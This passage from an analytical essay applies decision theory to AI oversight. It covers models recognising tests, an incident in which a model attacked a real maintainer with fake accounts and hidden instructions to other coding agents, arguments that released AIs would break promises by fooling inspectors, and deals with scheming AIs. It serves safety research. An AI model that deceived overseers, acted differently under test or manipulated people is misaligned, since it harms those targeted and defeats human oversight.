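The copy is equally accurate in the first two cases, but its act carries information about the original's act only in the second. Running each copy many times and predicting the act it chooses more often would raise *J* to 0.8 in the second case but leave it at 0 in the first.

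The prediction therefore depends on the system's policy, not on the draw. Once a system knows its policy and only the draw remains, the outcome is no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT gives no reason to treat the draw as Newcomb-like. The same is true under FDT, because the copy has the same probabilities as the system but its draw is independent.

The choice of a policy can still be Newcomb-like. Suppose an agent facing the standard prizes chooses a probability *p* of taking one box. The predictor runs one copy and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box. The agent can then expect

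*p* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000.

The expected payoff is $1,000,000 if *p* is 1 and $510,490 if *p* is 0.51, so the agent should always take one box. But if the predictor reads *p* and fills the box whenever it is above 0.5, choosing 0.51 is worth $1,000,490, which is $490 more than always taking one box. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the chooser to randomise. Real overseers may have no such rule, so a system would also need to know how its overseer turns her estimate of *p* into a decision.

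If an AI system complies 90% of the time, whether its decision is Newcomb-like depends on what causes the other 10%. If further reasoning would lead the system to comply every time, and the predictor has modelled that reasoning, the decision is Newcomb-like. But if the sampling settings produce a refusal one time in ten regardless of what the system concludes, the refusal is more like a slip of the tongue than a choice.

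### Whether a copy can repeat the draw

A predictor can sometimes reproduce the draw itself. Software usually generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, so a copy with the same seed and input should make the same choices if the rest of the computation is also the same. Her *J* could then be close to 1 even if every system had the same policy. However, an overseer who decides on Monday how to treat a system usually does not know which seed it will use on Tuesday.

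Developers can also remove the random draw by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable word. Even then, the same input can produce different outputs. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order in which its chips add numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two words are almost equally probable, the rounding can change which one ranks higher, and the model then continues from a different word.

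Small differences matter more for agents because they take many steps. If a copy has a 99% chance of matching the original at each step, it has only a 37% chance of matching for all 100 steps of a task. The final choice can still be predictable, because two runs can reach the same decision by different routes. A copy can predict very well when the model would refuse under almost any wording, but it predicts badly when the model is about equally likely to decide either way.

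### Tests that the model recognises

A rate measured in tests may also not apply elsewhere because the model can distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can do this. They collected transcripts of its work on several established tests, its real conversations with ChatGPT users, and simulated conversations in which it wrote new replies to its own users' messages. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then classified each transcript as a test or real use.

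The copy classified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. It mostly relied on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file named "solution". Many of the real conversations it misclassified involved people trying out the model's abilities or seeking help with schoolwork.

Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for two signs of awareness. One was an explicit statement that it was in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The other was reasoning about how someone would oversee or judge its work, which they call metagaming. The table's upper limits for simulated conversations follow from their finding that all three simulated rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones.

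| Measure | Tests | Simulated conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | at most about 14% | 5.38% |
| Model states that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% | at most about 0.05% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 62–76% | at most about 0.3% | 0.12% |

The last two rows use only the alignment tests. The gap between the first two rows matters because a model that could recognise a test if asked may not think about whether it is being tested while it works. The copy also had the advantage of reading the finished transcript and being asked to classify it. The first row is therefore better evidence of what a model could notice than of what it usually notices.

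The simulated conversations also had an advantage because GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies itself. A new model continuing an older model's conversation might find more signs that something is wrong.

Suppose one system reports its mistakes everywhere and another reports them only when it recognises a test. An overseer tests each system once and expects it to report mistakes in real use if it does so in the test. If the second system recognises 98.9% of tests, it will nearly always pass, and the overseer's *J* is 1 − 0.989 = 0.011. This exceeds the standard threshold of 0.001 but is far too low to be useful when the stakes are similar in size. If the second system recognises only 14% of tests, her *J* is 0.86.

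More tests help only if the system's failures to recognise them are independent. If the overseer ran ten independent tests and distrusted any system that failed at least one, her *J* would rise from 0.011 to about 0.10. But a model that recognises one exam-style question will probably recognise the next ten, so more tests of that kind may add almost nothing. If it recognises every test, her *J* stays at 0 however many she runs.

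The discussion so far assumes that a model behaves better when it notices a test. But it may behave worse if it thinks nothing in the test is real, since an attack on an imaginary company harms nobody. In that case, the test exaggerates how badly the model would behave elsewhere. An overseer who knows only that the model suspected a test cannot tell whether to raise or lower the rate.

### Situations that nobody has tried

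Running a model on past situations doesn't help predict what it will do in a new one. AISI's staff test AI models professionally, but they did not foresee what Mythos 5 would do. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying that the agents' activity was "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". AISI had set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the models towards more drastic methods. It had also given no instruction against manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed one.

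In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people use. It submitted a malicious change to a software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, a real person, into approving it. It also tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the challenge.

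After the incident, AISI could replay the situation that led to it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) started from a summary of the model's work up to just before the malicious submission. Such summaries are normal in long tasks, because the full record would not fit in the model's input. The researchers then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.

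They used each edited summary in two ways. In one, they let Mythos 5 continue its task for up to 50 turns while another AI model imitated the tools, so nothing reached the real internet. In the other, they asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer and what the challenge allowed.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the challenge. But it attacked just as often, and even with all 16 edits it attacked in every replay. An overseer who expected it to hold back because of these answers would have been wrong each time, and would have predicted the attacks correctly by replaying the task instead.

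The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This large drop shows that the model's conduct depended on what the summary contained. The outcome also varied between replays that began from the same point, although some of that variation may have come from the model that imitated the tools. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

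The mismatch was not unique to Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues found that six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that this would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they saw a clear mismatch in just three models.

These questions were about the facts and the rules. A person can sincerely say that speeding is dangerous and illegal, and still speed. The study shows that a model's correct judgement about an act is a poor substitute for seeing whether the model performs it. It leaves open whether the models would have predicted their own conduct correctly, because none of the questions asked what they would do next.

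Reading the model's reasoning may not be safer than asking questions, because the models reasoned explicitly about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model. Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it noticed a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" but say they have only indirect evidence of its cause.

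A monitor that accepted this reasoning would have wrongly expected no harm. The longer the model worked on the task, the more often its answers described the maintainer as simulated. An overseer who questioned it at the start could therefore have received a true answer that no longer described its reasoning when it acted.

### When the same rate supports different predictions

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges that differed in their details. Each challenge began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

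| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Off limits or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Off limits or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Off limits or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Off limits or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Off limits or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

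GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, so an overseer who sees only the rates cannot tell them apart. But there is reason to expect them to differ in a new situation. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something blocked it, such as a step it could not complete, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong or outside the task, and that judgment should depend less on how easy the attack is.

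The low rates for newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, but when asked about the purpose afterwards, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The newer Anthropic models showed much more of this awareness, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

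For GPT-6 Astra, the 32% rate may instead be too high an estimate for real use. In 89% of runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that its tools' results were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it thought no one could be hurt. The researchers point out that the attacks broke the limits of the challenge anyway, and they recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says that it is in one. Mythos 5, after all, had also described its targets as part of the exercise when it was attacking a real person.

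Anthropic found something similar when it simulated a separate incident involving Mythos 5. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at rates Anthropic found concerning. In every such case, the model had first stated, correctly, that its environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world.

### What an outside review could check

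Developers have to judge how their models will behave despite these gaps. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely to be pervasive in its models, and says it expects little harm from severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The limitations it lists include the possibilities that models recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

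METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was relatively light and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Evaluators in this position can look for gaps in a developer's reasoning, but they make no new observations of the models' behaviour.

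Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or removed passages. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it removed nothing, and that they made minor changes after its feedback without altering their conclusions.

Part of Anthropic's case is that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly. This concerns what the models are able to do, and is little evidence of what they would choose to do. Someone who trusts a system only because it is unable to cause a catastrophe would trust it just as much if it were willing to cause one, so her *J* for that choice is 0.

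## Ask whether the predictor would have acted differently: promises made by AI systems

Suppose a company has built an AI system that could become far more capable than people but does not share their goals. The company keeps it on isolated computers. The system says that if the company releases it, it will one day control enormous resources, and it promises to spend half of them on what humans want. By then it will be too powerful for anyone to punish, so the company has to predict whether it will keep its word.

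Poor human prediction matters more for promises made by AI systems than anywhere else in the argument, because an overseer who can watch a system do thousands of coding tasks still can't watch it decide what to do with half the universe.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The bargain resembles a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. To the agent, dying is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is safe in the city?

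A follower of CDT refuses because paying can't affect whether the driver rescued her. A follower of EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, where she doesn't know what the opaque box holds, but she also refuses to pay the driver. In the city she already knows she is safe, so paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee their own refusal, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them in the desert.

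A follower of FDT pays. The driver's judgement in the desert depends on the same decision function that determines what the follower does at the cash machine, so the follower considers what would have happened if that function's output had been "refuse". Yudkowsky and Soares say that followers of CDT and EDT would gladly bind themselves in advance to pay if they could. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it is also rational to do it without being bound. Critics can reply that binding oneself in the desert secures a rescue, whereas paying in the city achieves nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares show that the case is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, and they acknowledge that most people think it rational to take both boxes in that problem.

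The driver need not be a nearly perfect predictor. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), the driver detects lies 70% of the time, and FDT still recommends paying. With the payoffs above, an agent who would pay can expect 0.7 × $999,000 = $699,300, and one who would refuse can expect 0.3 × $1,000,000 = $300,000. The article *Parfit's Hitchhiker* likewise says that the problem is important even if the driver is only fairly good at reading faces.

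In the bargain with the AI system, the company corresponds to the driver and release corresponds to the rescue. The system decides whether to pay after it is free. But half of everything it gains is a much larger share than $1,000 out of $1,000,000, so the company has to predict more accurately than the driver does.

### Releasing a system on a guess

Soares thinks that people who hope for such bargains misunderstand FDT, which does not favour cooperation in general. An agent that follows FDT gives something up only if doing so gets it more of what it wants, which requires the other side's behaviour to depend on the agent's.

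He imagines people who examine a system they do not fully understand and put the chance that it will keep its promise at 50%. A 50% chance of half the universe is worth a quarter of the universe on average. That may look better than what they can expect from the next company's AI, so they release the system.

Much later, the system considers whether those people would have acted differently if it had been going to betray them. They would not have, because a treacherous system would have looked the same to them and they would have given it the same 50% estimate. Betrayal does not make the system less free, and it leaves it with twice as many resources. A system that follows FDT therefore breaks the promise.

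The 50% estimate could even be accurate, if half of all such systems kept their promises for reasons of their own, such as a liking for honesty. The people would still have released every system, so their *J* would be 0, and no system would have gained anything by being faithful.

People would probably approve trustworthy AI systems more often than treacherous ones, because some treachery is obvious. According to Soares, this gives a particular system no reason to keep its promise if its own treachery is well hidden. It has a reason only if people would have kept that same system locked up if it were going to break the promise.

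He also describes how a system might exploit people's partial understanding of it. A few parts that its inspectors find obscure could make it keep bargains only with those who understand those parts well enough to find a hidden password. People would see a mostly familiar mind and release it, and it would betray them. Another highly capable AI system would find the password, and the first system would keep its bargain with that one.

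Soares expects most attempts to fail before this point, either because the system manipulates people into releasing it or because the company releases it to keep up with competitors. He also doubts that anyone who could verify such a promise would need the bargain. If people can't tell whether a system would treat them well unconditionally, he argues, they can't tell whether it would do so because of a deal, which is a more complicated property. He guesses that people who understood enough to check the deal could probably build a system that shared their goals. But learning to check one promise may be easier, since it is a narrower task than designing a mind.

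### Used cars and programs that read each other

Yudkowsky and Soares give another version of the argument in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a laboratory negotiating with its AI while a reckless developer is two months away from building another AI that would destroy them both. The laboratory and its AI would both gain from an honest deal. Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to suppose that the AI can bind itself to one, but the laboratory still can't distinguish an AI that has done so from one that is lying or is sincerely wrong about what it will do later.

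They compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants $8,000. If the buyer can't tell which kind she is looking at, it seems she should buy whenever she thinks the car has more than an 80% chance of working. But a clever seller first works out whether she can tell, then shows working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. His record with mechanics therefore doesn't show how he will treat her, and her only protection is to learn to inspect cars.

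Two agents that can inspect each other are better able to cooperate. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wrote programs that play the prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. The researchers proved that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even when they are written in different programming languages. Another program, PrudentBot, also cooperates with programs like itself, but it defects against some programs that would cooperate whatever it did. A company that releases a system regardless of what the system will do resembles the programs that PrudentBot defects against.

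Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two very advanced AI systems could make each other keep promises, but that people could not take part. Proof stands in here for good reasoning of any kind. A person would need to understand how an AI makes decisions well enough for her own choice to depend on those decisions, but she would not need to prove a theorem about the AI.

She would also need to understand a system that does not exist yet. The AI that makes the promise is much weaker than the one that will have to keep it, and Yudkowsky and Soares point out that few adults feel bound by what they promised at age four. So even fully understanding the present system's intentions might not be enough.

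This makes the company's prediction something like a forecast of training again. Although the company can run the present system as often as it likes, it can't run what that system will become after further training or redesigning itself. Developers' record of being surprised by how training changes behaviour is therefore directly relevant here.

### How accurate the predictor must be

Neither version of the argument says how good people's predictions would have to be. Suppose that the resources the system would control are worth 1 to it, and that it promises a share *f*. People release it only if they predict that it will keep the promise, and they are right with probability *p* whether it would keep it or break it. The system can then expect:

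- if it would keep the promise: *p* × (1 − *f*)
- if it would break the promise: 1 − *p*

A system that would break its promise goes free only when people make a mistake. Being a system that keeps its promise is better when *p*(1 − *f*) > 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*p* > 1/(2 − *f*).

| Share promised | Accuracy must exceed |
|---|---|
| One millionth | 50.000025% |
| One percent | 50.25% |
| Half | 66.7% |
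| Nine tenths | 90.9% |

These thresholds are lower than the corresponding ones for Newcomb's problem, where a small prize worth half the large one required an accuracy of 75%. They are lower because the AI system has to keep its promise only if people have released it, whereas someone who takes one box gives up the small prize even if the box turns out to be empty.

The formula also implies that people who are right with probability *p* could expect a system to keep a promise of at most 2 − 1/*p* of its resources. That limit is a third if they are right 60% of the time and 89% if they are right 90% of the time.

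This assumes that the system gets nothing if people do not release it. A system that expects to escape, or a competitor to let it out, has less to gain from the deal. If staying locked up is worth 0.2 to the system, the accuracy needed for a half share rises from 66.7% to 72.7%. If staying locked up is worth 0.5, even perfect prediction is not enough, because keeping the promise leaves the system no better off than refusing the deal.

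The formula also assumes that the system reasons as FDT recommends, or has bound itself in advance. A system that followed CDT or EDT when its promise came due would break it, however accurate people's predictions had been. Nobody knows which theory, if any, a very advanced AI system would follow.

The best available figure for forecasting how training changes behaviour, 69.7% from Chen and colleagues' system, is slightly above the threshold for half the resources. But the models in that study were not trying to fool the forecaster, and an AI system that wants to be free has a strong reason to try.

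### When the system can deceive

Philosophers have discussed the same problem in people. David Gauthier argued that it is in a person's interest to be truly trustworthy, because others will then make agreements with her. Parfit (2001) objected that she would do even better to appear trustworthy but break promises whenever that benefited her. Gauthier answered that people are too translucent for this, since they cannot always hide their intentions while they negotiate.

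AI systems might be more or less translucent than people. They have no facial expressions to reveal their intentions, but developers can copy them, test them and examine their internal activity. The formula assumes that people are equally good at recognising faithful systems and treacherous ones, so whether it applies depends on how these differences affect each kind.

To drop that assumption, let *a* be the probability that people release the system if it would keep its promise, and *b* the probability that they release it if it would not. Keeping the promise is better when *a*(1 − *f*) > *b*, or

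*a*/*b* > 1/(1 − *f*).

A system has reason to honour a promise of a half share only if people are more than twice as likely to release a faithful system as a treacherous one. The ratio must exceed ten for a nine-tenths share and about 1.01 for a one percent share. The largest share a system has reason to honour is 1 − *b*/*a*, where *a* is the probability that people release a faithful system and *b* is the probability that they release a treacherous one.

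| Who decides on release | *a* | *b* | Average accuracy | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases every system | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0% |
| Equally good at recognising both kinds | 0.55 | 0.45 | 55% | 18% |
| Often fooled by treacherous systems | 0.9 | 0.8 | 55% | 11% |
| Releases very few systems | 0.2 | 0.02 | 59% | 90% |

Skilful deception raises *b* but probably has little effect on *a*, since a faithful system has nothing to hide. The two predictors in the middle rows both have an average accuracy of 55%, but the one that treacherous systems often fool can secure a smaller share.

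The last row shows that caution can more than make up for this. These people wrongly refuse 80% of faithful systems, so their overall accuracy is poor. But they accept only 2% of treacherous systems, which gives a system good reason to be faithful even when that requires a very large sacrifice.

But caution helps only if some of the evidence is hard to fake. If treacherous systems pass every check as often as faithful ones, stricter checks lower *a* and *b* by the same proportion, so the ratio stays at 1. In the earlier example of dishonest systems that recognised 98.9% of tests, the overseer could secure a share of only 1.1%.

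A faithful system would have reason to help people recognise that it is faithful, and might explain its own workings or offer tools for examining them. But Yudkowsky and Soares warn that people could not tell whether the tools worked, and a treacherous system could offer equally convincing ones. Deception therefore breaks the assumption of equal accuracy in a way that favours Soares's argument, unless people have a test that they understand and the system cannot fake.

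### Small shares and simulations

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts Soares's argument about large shares but thinks Soares has not shown that humans would get nothing. He thinks misaligned AI systems are fairly likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on satisfying people now alive. He adds that such a system might still kill hundreds of millions of people in a conflict before it spent anything on the survivors.

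Under the formula, smaller shares require less accuracy. For a millionth, people need an accuracy of only 50.000025%, so almost any ability to recognise treachery would seem to be enough. Soares answers that *p* has to be right for the particular system, and that a very advanced system could investigate its own case. If it found, perhaps by scanning brains, that people had been looking at the wrong part of its code, it would know that their decision had not depended on its choice, and a smaller share would make no difference.

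He applies this to a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach. To refuse even that, the AI would need to put the chance that people's decision had depended on its own below 10⁻²⁴. Soares thinks it could, since this takes about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses provide. The arithmetic is about right, but nobody can test whether such confidence about a past human judgement is possible. The AI would also have to be equally sure that its own reasoning contained no mistakes.

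David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, tries to avoid the need for human prediction. He proposes that if humanity builds an AI that shares its goals, and humanity then spreads through space, it should run many realistic simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. If a misaligned AI takes over one of these simulated worlds and permanently commits itself to leaving the humans on Earth alone, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. If it doesn't make that commitment, they give it at most a computer to run on.

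An AI that has just taken over the real Earth would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability that it is. An AI that spares Earth gains ten planets if it is simulated and loses one if it is not. If it values all planets equally, it should spare Earth when 10*q* > 1 − *q*, or when *q* is more than 1/11 (about 9%). Matolcsi thinks *q* would be considerably higher.

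The simulators reward the AI for what they have seen it do, so they don't need to predict anything. If the AI is simulated, its choice causes the reward, so a follower of CDT has the same reason to spare Earth as a follower of FDT. Neal's argument about a chooser who might be inside the predictor's simulation works the same way.

Soares doubts that enough civilisations survive to provide the necessary resources. As Matolcsi quotes him, if humanity needed 75 even-odds events to go its way to succeed, the survivors could hardly use everything they had to buy a single star for the losers. Matolcsi considers such odds far too pessimistic. Greenblatt also thinks it very unlikely that more than 99.9% of civilisations in humanity's position lose control, and he expects the rest to have enough resources for everyone.

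Soares also objects that an AI could recognise the real world, because only the real world contains enough computing power for everything the AI plans to do. Matolcsi answers that the AI would have to commit before it is clever enough to find out whether it is in the real world, and refrain from investigating until it has committed.

If the proposal works, poor predictions by people today do not rule out every bargain. But *q* depends on what unknown civilisations will do, which is no easier to forecast than what an AI system will do. The proposal also aims to save only a planet or so, and Matolcsi agrees that losing the rest of the universe would be a tragedy.

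### Deals that pay afterwards

Other proposals concern systems too weak to seize power. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on misaligned AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future. Such a system can expect its developer to replace it soon with a more capable one, which may have different goals. It may therefore prefer a modest reward from people to a future run by its successor.

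In a typical deal, the system would stop sabotaging its work, reveal security weaknesses, or demonstrate that it is misaligned. In return, the developer would give money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools to investigate whether the system had complied. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes a similar deal for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, with payment only after people have checked that the system complied.

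Here the people who decide on payment act after the system does. Let *J* now be the probability that they pay a system that complied, minus the probability that they pay one that did not. If the system loses *c* by complying and the reward is worth *V*, it should comply when *J* > *c*/*V*. This is the same inequality as in Newcomb's problem, but the system's choice now causes the payment, so CDT, EDT and FDT all imply the same choice. If investigators would pay 90% of the systems that complied and 30% of those that did not, *J* would be 0.6, and a system should comply whenever *c* is less than 60% of *V*.

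How much people still have to predict about an AI system depends on what they are buying from it. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* distinguishes goods that people can check immediately from those they can check only later. If a system demonstrates a hidden ability to sabotage its work, people can check that immediately and need not trust the system about anything else. Research on a difficult problem, however, may take years to check.

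A promise not to seize power is the hardest to obtain in exchange for a reward. Nearly every running copy of the system would have to keep it in every important situation, for a long time. If the system broke it successfully, nobody could then withhold the reward. People would therefore have to predict whether the system would keep its word, as in the original bargain. The same work recommends short deals that people can verify quickly.

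These deals also reverse the roles in Parfit's story. Once the system has helped, people have no immediate reason to pay it, so it has to predict whether they will. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will honour the deal, the *J* of 0.6 in the example falls to 0.3. Redwood Research considers this the main obstacle, though it is cautiously optimistic that people can overcome it. AI systems cannot enforce contracts in court, and a company can train a system to believe false things.

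Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that researchers often mislead models in experiments, so a model has good reason to suspect that an offer is another test. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) sets out rules meant to let a model trust a company's honest offers. According to Transformer, the people behind such policies want companies to mark genuine offers with a special tag and to compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. The drawback is that some useful tests depend on deception.

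There is a little evidence about how models respond to real offers. Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, gave Claude 3 Opus the chance to object to tasks instead of pretending to comply. In some versions, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Transformer reports that the model took the deal more than 75% of the time, and that the researchers donated $4,000. But the money had no more effect than an offer to take the model's objections to Fish. The experiment shows that an offer can change what a model does when people can see the result immediately. It did not test whether a model would keep a promise once it no longer needed anything from them.

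## Look for cases that need no skilled forecaster

A company that relies on an AI system's promise has to predict what the system will do. But an AI system can also face a Newcomb-like decision when nobody has predicted anything. The simplest case involves two copies of the same model.

Suppose a developer runs two copies of a model with the same weights on deterministic software, so the same input always produces the same output. Both copies receive the same input. They play a prisoner's dilemma in which each copy's goal is to get as many points as possible for itself. The table shows how many points one copy gets.

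| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Neither copy can affect the other. CDT recommends defecting, because defecting earns more whatever the other copy does. But unless the hardware fails, the copies will make the same choice, so each will earn 3 points if they cooperate or 1 if they defect. EDT and FDT therefore recommend cooperating. The developer doesn't need to know which choice the copies will make for their choices to match.

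Neal's causal argument for taking one box does not apply here, because it relies on a simulated chooser who cares what the real one receives. In this case, each copy cares only about its own points.

The copies need not be perfectly alike. Let *m* be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice, whichever choice that is. Under EDT, the two options are worth:

- cooperating: 3*m*
- defecting: *m* × 1 + (1 − *m*) × 5 = 5 − 4*m*

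Cooperating is better when 3*m* > 5 − 4*m*, that is, when *m* exceeds 5/7 (about 71%). Here *J* = 2*m* − 1, so *J* must exceed 3/7 (about 0.43).

As with an overseer's accuracy, a high overall match rate is not enough. If two copies have defected in every game so far, their perfect match rate is poor evidence of what one would do if the other cooperated.

### What makes copies differ

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. If two copies each cooperate with a probability of 0.9, independently of each other, their choices match 82% of the time, which is more than 5/7. But as with the random refusals discussed earlier, a copy that already knows this probability learns nothing about the other's choice from its own, so EDT recommends defecting.

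*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* (2026) explains that the situation is different for a copy that does not know its own probability of cooperating. If it cooperates, that is evidence that this probability is high, and the other copy has the same probability. If it considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely, *m* is 2/3, just below the threshold, and EDT recommends defecting. If it considers probabilities near 0 and 1 more likely, following a distribution called the Jeffreys prior, *m* is 3/4 and EDT recommends cooperating.

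The rounding differences described earlier can also cause the copies to produce different outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that differences between runs had a negligible effect on word probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8.

In practice, copies usually receive different inputs, which can matter more. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) gave 14 models realistic stories structured like a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game. When the researchers added the numerical payoffs, the models chose what was best for everyone 10.6 percentage points less often. According to *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026), Polignano and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a pirate or a political figure changed its answers and its accuracy in mathematics. The same paper describes experiments by Proverbio and colleagues in which models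 cooperated more when instructed in English than in Arabic or Mandarin. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) also found large differences between languages, but its Arabic and Chinese instructions described the objective differently, so language may not be the only cause.

Other changes make little difference. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), replacing "Now make your decision" with "Please make your decision now" had no detectable effect on cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) retold a game about contributing to a shared fund as a story about a community project. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 94% of its tokens in both versions. The model o1-mini tended to keep its tokens in both, but its share of free riders fell from 69% to 46% in the single run with the story.

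None of these experiments directly measured how often two copies with different prompts make the same choice, but the difference in cooperation rates sets an upper limit. If a model cooperates 90% of the time with one prompt and 75% with another, copies with those prompts can make the same choice at most 85% of the time.

### Telling models how similar they are

AI agents that meet in a market or a negotiation often run on models from the same family. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how models act when told that the other player resembles them. The researchers told nine models to maximise their own points in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They also told each model how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and that the other agent had the same information. They collected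 ten answers at each similarity level.

When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but returned to defecting at higher levels, and GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout. With ten answers per level, a rate such as 70% is uncertain by about 15 points in either direction, but the difference between always and never cooperating is clear.

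With these payoffs, defecting always gains a player 1 point, and the other player's cooperation is always worth 2, so the earlier condition *J* > *s*/*L* requires *J* to be above 0.5. Whether "60% similar" meets this condition depends on what the phrase means. In most of the models' written reasoning, it meant that the other player would copy the model's choice with a probability of 60% and otherwise defect. That gives a *J* of 0.6, so EDT recommends cooperating. But if 60% is the probability of a match whichever choice the model makes, *J* is only 0.2, and EDT recommends defecting. Cooperating would then require a similarity above 75%.

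Several models responded to the stakes much as this calculation predicts. When Kundu and colleagues made each player's cooperation worth 3 more points to the other, the threshold under the first reading fell from 50% to 20%. Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma (another Google model) then almost always cooperated once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%. The models' reasoning was mostly about their own points and rarely about the total for both players, so kindness to a similar agent does not seem to explain the results.

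But some models also responded to irrelevant details. When the researchers gave the same information as a percentage difference, Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. In another test, they told the models the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't help predict how an agent will play. Only DeepSeek and Gemma mostly ignored these scores, and even so, when the score was 100%, DeepSeek cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%.

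Kundu and colleagues then calculated real similarity scores by comparing five models' answers on existing tests, and let the models play one another. Each player earns 1 point if both defect and 2 if both cooperate. The models averaged 1.73 points when the similarity scores came from a test of moral choices, and 1.02 when they came from a very hard knowledge test, on which the models gave different answers. When the models instead judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on the hard test, they gave higher similarity scores and averaged 1.62 points.

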